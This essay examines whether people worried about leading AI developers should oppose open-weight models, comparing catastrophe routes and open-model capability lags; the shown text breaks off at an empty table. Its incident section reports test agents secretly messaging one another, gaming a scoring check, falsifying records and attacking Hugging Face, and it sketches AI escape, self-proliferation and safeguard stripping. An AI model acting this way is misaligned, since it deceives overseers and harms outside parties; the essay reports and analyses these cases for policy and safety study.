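# Open-weight AI models and AI safety strategy: oppose or tolerate them if the main danger lies with the leading developers?

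## What is an open-weight model, and where might an AI catastrophe start?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and provides access through its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Open-weight models spread quickly during 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests to many different models. The open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, though Vercel's customers are only part of the market.

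People in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, also disagree about these models. Some expect a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, to begin inside one of the leading developers, the few companies or state projects that train the most capable models at a given time. Others expect it to come once many people have dangerous capabilities. Publishing a model makes its capabilities widely available, which gives people who fear wide access an obvious reason to object. Those who fear the leading developers have no such obvious reason, and they disagree about whether to oppose, tolerate or welcome open models.

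### Weights, training and the word "open"

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the prediction. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. A computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, programming and chemistry. According to Gillin, the open-weight models available in 2026 range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters.

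Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. Running the finished model takes far less, and so does fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change the model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, for example. Developers fine-tune their own models before release so that the models follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can therefore skip the initial training and redo the fine-tuning. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies the weights as the component that matters most for governance.

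Many people call open-weight models "open source", but few meet the strict definition. Open-source software comes with everything needed to study, rebuild and share it. For an AI model, that means the training code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. With only the weights, an outsider can run and alter a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Some releases are more complete, such as the national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

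Licences also differ. Amazon's licence for its Ergo model lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, within an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Other developers set narrower commercial terms. The wording of a licence has limited value for safety, because a developer can do little to enforce it against a stranger who has downloaded the model. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence expressly prohibited this.

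### What a developer gives up by publishing

A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, suspend an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It can also give different customers different safeguards. In November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic began selling one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is chiefly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this, because everyone downloads the same file.

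Publication also lets people run the model in private, and hardware limits this less than it used to. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Apple desktop computers. Many users will still prefer to rent an open model from a hosting company, which can do some monitoring, but a user with something to hide doesn't have to use one.

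Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warn that users can also disable the protections that the developer built in and, with enough skill and computing power, fine-tune the model to give it harmful capabilities that it lacked on release. A safety test before release is therefore weak evidence of how modified copies will behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of published models as relatively easy to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice reported getting past the safeguards of open models from Google and Meta within minutes, according to Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*.

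Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. But Meta assessed its own model, and good results for the released version would not show how a deliberately altered copy behaves. Özcan and colleagues also point to research in which users unintentionally damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard evaluations often did not detect the damage.

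These risks are more serious because a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. If it discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and Seger and colleagues observe that people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason to keep the old one. Developers also build variants of released models. They have built more than 170,000 on Qwen, the open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese press account of a survey by the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Withholding weights, unlike publishing them, can be reversed later, and Seger and colleagues rely on this difference when they recommend that developers keep some highly capable models closed "at least initially".

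The same features make open models attractive. A company can keep confidential data on its own machines, a researcher can look inside the model, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off access. Seger and colleagues accept that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to the time they wrote, but they worry about what happens as models grow more capable and argue for restricting some future ones.

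### Who publishes weights in late 2026, and who does not

Chinese companies supply most of the capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. Since then, Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral has published the weights of Large 4 (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). American companies became more active in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Nvidia and Google also publish families of open-weight models, called Nemotron and Gemma respectively.

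Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed. The flagships they launched in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, are available only through paid or controlled services. "Open" and "closed" describe individual models better than they describe companies, because some companies release both kinds. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, launched Qwen4-Max in November as a closed model.

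Amazon (2026) published a comparison with Ergo that sets eight open-weight models beside five closed ones on twelve benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability. A closed model has the top score on eleven. The exception is DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 75.2. Amazon ran many of the tests itself and had an open model to promote, so a result favouring closed models is more credible than one favouring open models would have been. The best open models are close behind, however. Hedlin notes that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

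### Four routes to catastrophe

Fears of an AI catastrophe cover several quite different events, and it matters for policy where each would start.

A catastrophe might start with an AI escaping human control inside a leading developer. Suppose a company lets its newest, unreleased model write the code and run the experiments for that model's successor, with other AI systems checking the work. During training, the model acquired a goal that nobody intended, and the checking systems miss it. The successor is more capable and is given access to more of the company's computers. It pursues the same goal and resists correction. Nobody outside the company has had access to any of these models. This example is invented, but the Singapore Consensus reports that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of safety work and oversight internally. It lists how to verify that the supervising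 systems are themselves trustworthy as an open research problem.

Published scenarios of an AI takeover tend to follow this pattern and to leave open models out. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* complains that AI 2027, a widely read forecast, gives them no part in its story, and that another scenario, How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years, never mentions them. The essay also quotes a reason for the neglect from Situational Awareness, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner: practically all progress on frontier algorithms now happens inside the laboratories. (The frontier is the highest level of capability that any existing model has reached, whether or not the public can use it.)

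A catastrophe could also start in the same places with an AI that does exactly as it is told, if people at a developer or in a government use it to seize power. A president might, for example, replace much of the civil service, the police command and the intelligence staff with AI systems that answer to him alone, then lose an election and order them to keep him in office. Earlier rulers in that position needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some of those people could refuse. Better technical control over AI would not help, and might make matters worse, because the danger lies in who holds that control. People well outside AI safety also worry about concentrated control of AI. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that advanced AI should not be in the hands of a small number of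 companies. His company also has a commercial interest in that argument.

The centralised-developer scenario covers two cases, an AI escaping inside a leading developer and insiders seizing power. In both, the AI systems that decide the outcome belong to a very small number of organisations.

A catastrophe could also start with hostile users. For example, a small group that wants to black out a city but has no skilled hackers could download a capable open model, remove its safeguards and have it find and exploit weaknesses in the electricity operator's software. Seger and colleagues name attacks on critical infrastructure and help with new biological or chemical weapons as the main forms of such misuse. Özcan and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warn against taking comfort from this, because capabilities are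 rising and the first clear evidence of danger might be the disaster itself. The warning is fair, but it also means that the case for this route rests more on forecasts than on events.

Finally, an open model might escape human control outside any laboratory, without anyone intending harm. For example, someone might set up an agent, a model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, and tell it to earn money online. The agent could then rent servers, copy itself onto them and keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. A closed model would have to steal its own weights to do this, but an open model can download them, and its developer cannot switch off the copies. Seger and colleagues call this behaviour self-proliferation and regard it as more speculative than the other dangers they discuss.

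In the diffuse-access scenario, the catastrophe starts because many actors, some of them malicious or careless, can use a dangerous capability. This scenario includes misuse by hostile users and the uncontrolled spread of an open model. The two scenarios overlap somewhat, because criminals can also misuse a closed service, and if someone stole a closed model's weights, the result would be much like an open release.

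This distinction matters for policy because a rule against publishing powerful weights acts directly on the diffuse-access scenario but only indirectly on the centralised-developer one. Unpublished weights still sit in the data centre where the catastrophe would begin. The rule could change the risk there only by changing how developers compete, who can study the models, how widely power is spread, or which laws can pass.

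Campaigning against open weights also uses up limited time, money and goodwill with legislators. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the AI safety community, declares himself neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open-weight AI will be sustainable in the long term, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than use up political capital on an immediate ban. Others who share his concern about AI think that waiting is dangerous. How much effort should people who expect an AI catastrophe to start inside a leading developer or a government put into restricting open models?

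## If a leading developer causes the disaster, what do open models change?

People who expect a catastrophe to start at a leading developer have an argument for tolerating open-weight models. Only a few laboratories can afford the computing needed to train the most capable models, so those models exist there first. Staff can use a new model for the company's own research before releasing it to customers. A disaster could therefore begin at that stage, and a ban on publishing weights would not prevent it, because the company never meant to publish its weights.

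danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes this case on the forum LessWrong. The author, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, sees the main danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger successors until nobody can contain the result. On this account, today's open models are not intelligent enough to start that process and cannot work on their own for long enough. A smaller company could not start it with a downloaded model either, because the research takes huge amounts of computing. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and points out that they could do so without banning open models.

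The author's employer gains from that conclusion, but Anthropic, which sells closed models, also warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #193*, the company has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. A company selling shares has reasons to sound impressive as well as a duty to disclose risks, so the statement is better evidence of where this work happens than of how soon it will succeed.

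The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for tolerating open models in November 2023, when they were much weaker. He thought that almost every open release so far had done more good than harm, and that nearly all the existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) came from large laboratories advancing capabilities. He accepted that open models would lead to more scams and propaganda, but expected ordinary law to be enough to deal with them. He would change his mind if open models began advancing the frontier instead of following closed ones, or if there were open code for agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet.

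Neither has clearly happened, but both are closer than they were. An open model has the top score on one software engineering test in Amazon's comparison. Millidge was writing about models that mostly answered questions, whereas the models of 2026 run programs and use tools for long stretches. His reasoning still holds as long as closed laboratories stay well ahead, but his verdict on the 2023 releases does not automatically apply to later ones.

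*Thoughts on open source AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which its author only half endorses. In its scenario, the best open model is two years behind the best closed one, and people use the closed one to detect and stop attacks. As long as they can trust the closed model, open models will not kill them. Someone who expects the leading developer's own model to turn on its makers cannot rely on this argument, because it depends on the closed model being well behaved. The author says so in a footnote and advises such readers to concentrate on proprietary AI instead.

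Rules that would address the danger inside a laboratory differ from a ban on open weights because they govern what a developer does with a model that nobody else has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined some on 30 November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, had gone further in June. He argued that a laboratory that has the best model and claims to want a slowdown should make sure its own organisation cannot use that model for frontier research (quoted in Willison, 2026).

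### Where accidents have happened so far

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

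The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit the weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent internal model. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they were all fetching software through the same internal store. They started leaving one another messages by creating folders in it.

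About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. They set about fooling this check, though OpenAI had apparently not built one. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments to others. On 11 July the effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, some of which had first noted that it lay outside their task. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

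The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The totals are therefore approximate. The account covers only one week, and the investigators' brief did not include earlier incidents during training or a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally considers the attack a major warning shot, meaning a limited disaster that could move governments to act before a larger one. She thinks it might be the last such warning. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but agrees that there is reason for concern. The disagreement about volition matters little for policy on open models, because either way the agents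 crossed a boundary that OpenAI had set and attacked another company.

Anthropic, another closed developer, has had a problem similar to OpenAI's. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

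These incidents support the first half of the argument for tolerance. The models were closed, the organisations running them had plenty of money and expertise, and a ban on open weights would not have changed any step of the Hugging Face attack.

The known accidents do not show that open models are safer, because a count of them mostly reflects where the strongest agents run and who keeps records. OpenAI was running a huge number of capable agents at once, and it kept records that outsiders could read afterwards. Hardly anyone could run a downloaded model on that scale, and a private user whose agent broke into something might never notice or might keep quiet. Open models are also acquiring the relevant skills. Zvi notes that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was able to compromise the Firefox browser.

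### Less money, more hurry

A ban on open weights could still affect the leading developers indirectly, by removing cheap competitors. Customers would then have to pay the closed developers or do without. Some opponents of a ban therefore object that it would give more money to the organisations that cause most of the risk.

Open models push prices down. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic medicines, which hold down the price of branded ones. The amount of money at stake is less clear. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, gives Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about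 a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. Mozilla, where Krikorian is chief technology officer, has signed an open letter defending open models.

If those figures are roughly right, closed models bring in about twelve times as much money as open ones for the same amount of work. If all the work now done on open models moved to closed ones at today's closed prices, the closed developers' revenue would rise by about half. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since much of that work is worth doing only when it is cheap, although closed developers could also raise their prices once the competition had gone. Open models therefore seem to reduce the leading developers' revenue meaningfully, but not by enough to stop them from continuing. These companies also pay for training with investors' money, and Zvi reports that OpenAI, after struggling to raise funds in late 2026,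 still obtained a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law is meant to slow the laboratories, presumably by letting anyone sell their product. But it would exempt internal and research models, so a company could sell only weaker models and keep its best one for its own research. This is the situation feared by people who expect an AI to escape control inside a laboratory.

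Competition also makes companies hurry. Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that while one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released Astra even though the people who tested it had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

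Her examples are of closed companies racing one another. Open models add to the pressure when they are good enough to take customers away, as they sometimes are. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July 2026. An open release might even trigger OpenAI's clause about competitors. But if every open model disappeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that if American laboratories slowed down, the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones, which publish most of the capable open models.

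Someone worried about the leading developers has reason to welcome the revenue those developers lose to open models, but not the extra pressure to hurry. Both effects look small compared with that of the race among the closed companies.

### Do open releases speed up the leaders?

Publishing weights also spreads knowledge. The files reveal the model's design, and many developers describe their training methods when they release a model. If a leading laboratory learns a better method from a release, that release has helped it build the dangerous system sooner. Some people who are content with open weights would still oppose publishing a new algorithm that drastically cut the computing needed for a given capability or made models much better at planning and acting over long periods.

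Much knowledge now flows from the leading developers to their followers. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They benefit from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, researchers' blog posts and stolen secrets. The estimate does not cover what the Americans learn from Chinese publications. That omission could matter because, as Millidge concedes, industrial laboratories can exploit a successful idea much faster than anyone else.

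Millidge grants that open models draw more people into capabilities research, but he thinks a ban would hurt safety research more. Companies have a direct commercial reason to train larger models, and they can build most products through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computers. But most research on controlling models needs the weights.

On balance, open releases probably speed up the leading developers a little, and more when a release comes with a new method. A ban on open weights is poorly suited to this problem because a developer could keep its weights private and still publish the method.

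### Research that needs the weights

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Millidge expects it to advance through practical experiment rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and most people who could do the experiments work outside the leading laboratories. In 2023 he guessed that even the largest laboratories had no more than about 50 people each working on alignment and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. There were far more academics and hobbyists, and he thought they tried a wider range of ideas.

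To show what open models contributed, Millidge asks what would have happened if everyone had stopped publishing large models in 2019, leaving BERT, an early Google language model, as the last open one. Researchers could still have done a lot of probing, in which they train a small program to detect what information a model's internal signals carry. But they would have lost almost all later interpretability work on language models, because it relied on open models, especially OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama. One of Millidge's examples is sparse coding, which separates the tangled signals inside a model into pieces that people can interpret. Groups smaller than Anthropic made significant contributions to it. Another is activation addition, in which a researcher shifts a model's behaviour without further training by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal signals while it runs. Outsiders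 also had little chance to experiment with training on human feedback, the usual way of making a model helpful and polite, until Meta released Llama.

EleutherAI, a research group that was especially worried about catastrophic risks, was an early publisher of open models and shared them so that safety researchers could look inside them, according to *Navigating the open source AI landscape*.

Millidge's examples all date from 2023 or earlier, and important alignment work also happens inside closed laboratories. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test remedies on them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, values them as a testing ground. Anthropic has the weights of its own models, so the need for deep access does not by itself require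 anyone to publish weights. It is a reason to give more people access, which a developer could do by inviting them in.

The Hugging Face investigation was one such invitation. The three investigators read agents' raw reasoning, used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, and returned to the premises twice when they needed more data. They diagnosed a failure but did not repair it, so their work does not refute Millidge's remark that people can do almost nothing to align a model through its inputs and outputs alone. But no open release could have supplied the records they used. OpenAI chose whom to admit and could remove confidential material from the published report.

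METR has since said that outsiders would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to conduct a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally they would also find out how a model behaves when trained without certain parts of that data. Of these, published weights would only let them run the models. A release that was open source in the strict sense would also help with the training data.

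Outside research is still the best reason for someone who fears the leading developers to value open models. The strength of that reason depends on whether findings from an open model also hold for stronger closed ones. Millidge doubts that a model as weak as GPT-2 is enough for solving alignment. If it is enough, new open releases add little, because researchers can keep using the old ones. Otherwise, researchers need open models that keep up somewhat with the frontier, and those are the releases that most alarm people who worry about misuse.

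### Will anyone publish the most dangerous models?

These effects may not last. Once AI is powerful enough, its developer will probably have strong reasons not to release its weights, because doing so would give away an enormous commercial advantage. The government concerned will probably have strong reasons to prevent release too, because it would arm the country's rivals. If so, the models that could take over the world will never be open, whatever campaigners do about today's models.

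One participant in an online debate about alignment research said that the reasonable people they had talked to doubted that open models would be very important for existential risk in more than 20% of possible futures. This rough figure comes from private conversations, not a survey, and a danger that was very important in one future out of five would still deserve attention. But it is consistent with a comment in the forum thread *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, where a contributor says it is a false impression that AI safety people greatly fear the direct consequences of opening current models.

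The participant who gave the 20% figure also listed exceptions. Before AI could greatly speed up research in many fields, terrorists might use an open model to start an epidemic on the scale of Covid, though probably not one that caused extinction. Someone might also publish a powerful model years after its invention, perhaps in a world that AI had already transformed. And the incentives might not be what they seem. Some developers publish out of conviction, and others gain when models are free, as a chip manufacturer does if free models increase demand for its chips.

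A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* says that new ways of fine-tuning a published model or giving it tools could suddenly make it dangerous. The commenter thinks this might happen in 1–5% of futures and suggests accepting the risk, because there are probably larger threats elsewhere.

So far developers have followed the predicted pattern only in part. The leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute. Meta fits the pattern less clearly. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* once called Meta "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases. daily.dev later reported that Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its newest models, and in October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open.

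Governments are also undecided about open models. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, though The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary. Leicht expects states to take control of powerful AI as they did with tanks and missiles, and notes that American officials are already "flirting with restrictions on open source".

The releases of 2026 do not refute the forecast, which is about models more powerful than any of them. But anyone who relies on the forecast is also relying on developers and officials to recognise the dangerous model before its weights are public, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

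## How far behind are open models, and is the gap long enough to matter?

The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. If open models were many years behind, a catastrophe at a leading developer would probably come before anyone could download a comparable system, but if they were only weeks behind, keeping a dangerous model inside a company would barely delay public access to a comparable one.

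### Counting back from an open model

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, the group used this index to put open models' average lag at three months. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

Those 8 points are roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. The figures in months and points can differ like this because a lag in months is usually counted from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the points measure how far the open model still has to go. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The scores are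 also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, below GPT-5, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in its tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, the models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

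AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long task, even if it has the skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index. The two institutions use different tests, so Epoch's figure doesn't establish that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

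The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a longer estimate. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit the test results. It assumes that a model succeeds at a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high.

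CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, a model six months older, overall, and like Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on hacking. The hacking result agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

The two governments also tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give the lag in months, but the gap was large. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so on 20 of 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated network attack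 in one attempt out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

### Why one model can be two months behind and eight

On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models two months older. CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer mainly because CAISI used different tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems, too close to the maximum to show which model was better. The differences were much larger on tests whose questions are at least partly secret. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with partly secret questions, they scored 46% and 79%.

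Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model until it does well on them. A 2026 analysis of seventeen benchmarks, posted on an online forum, found the same pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its longer estimate of the gap more credible than DeepSeek's.

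Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use the open model through another host instead of the Chinese developer's own service, and that host's version may perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them itself.

The size of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, on a widely cited index from the company Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. Open models can therefore match one closed model within a few months while the best closed model is still well ahead of all of them.

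In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%. This counts against claims that the gap has closed or no longer matters. Uren (2026) argued in a June newsletter that progress in open models had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos moot, because restricting one model could no longer keep strong hacking abilities from criminals. The Next Web made a similar claim in the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro later won one software engineering test, which shows that an open model can lead in one skill but not that open models have caught up overall.

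Distillation can shorten the lag because a follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself. ChinaTalk estimates that following closely, through distillation and other forms of copying, halves the Chinese lag. But a follower can copy only what it can get the stronger model to produce. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A plausible reason is that closed services block many requests for working attacks, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

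### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy or that evaluators have been able to test. The centralised-developer scenario begins with a model that may be neither on sale nor open to testing by evaluators. The best evidence about such models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

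METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

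METR did not compare these models with open ones, but the first had finished training in July and Anthropic had still not released it in early November. If an internal model is up to four months ahead of the best product, and open models are four to eight months behind that product, open models could be as much as a year behind what Anthropic's staff use. This estimate is rough, because a model that finished training earlier is not necessarily better than everything on sale.

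Zvi also writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Open models' lag behind released products could therefore stay at four months while their lag behind the leader's best internal model grew.

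Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike most research.

### What a lag of four months is worth

Suppose that capability, measured for instance by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. An open model that matches the leader's model of four months ago is one doubling behind, or half as capable as the leader's current model. Now suppose that AI does most of the leader's research and makes its progress ten times as fast. In four months, the leader would make forty months of ordinary progress, or ten doublings, and its newest model would be about a thousand times as capable as the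 one it had at the start.

More generally, if the lag is L months and the leader moves at s times the ordinary pace, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(sL/4). The table shows this factor for three lags.

| Leader's pace | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
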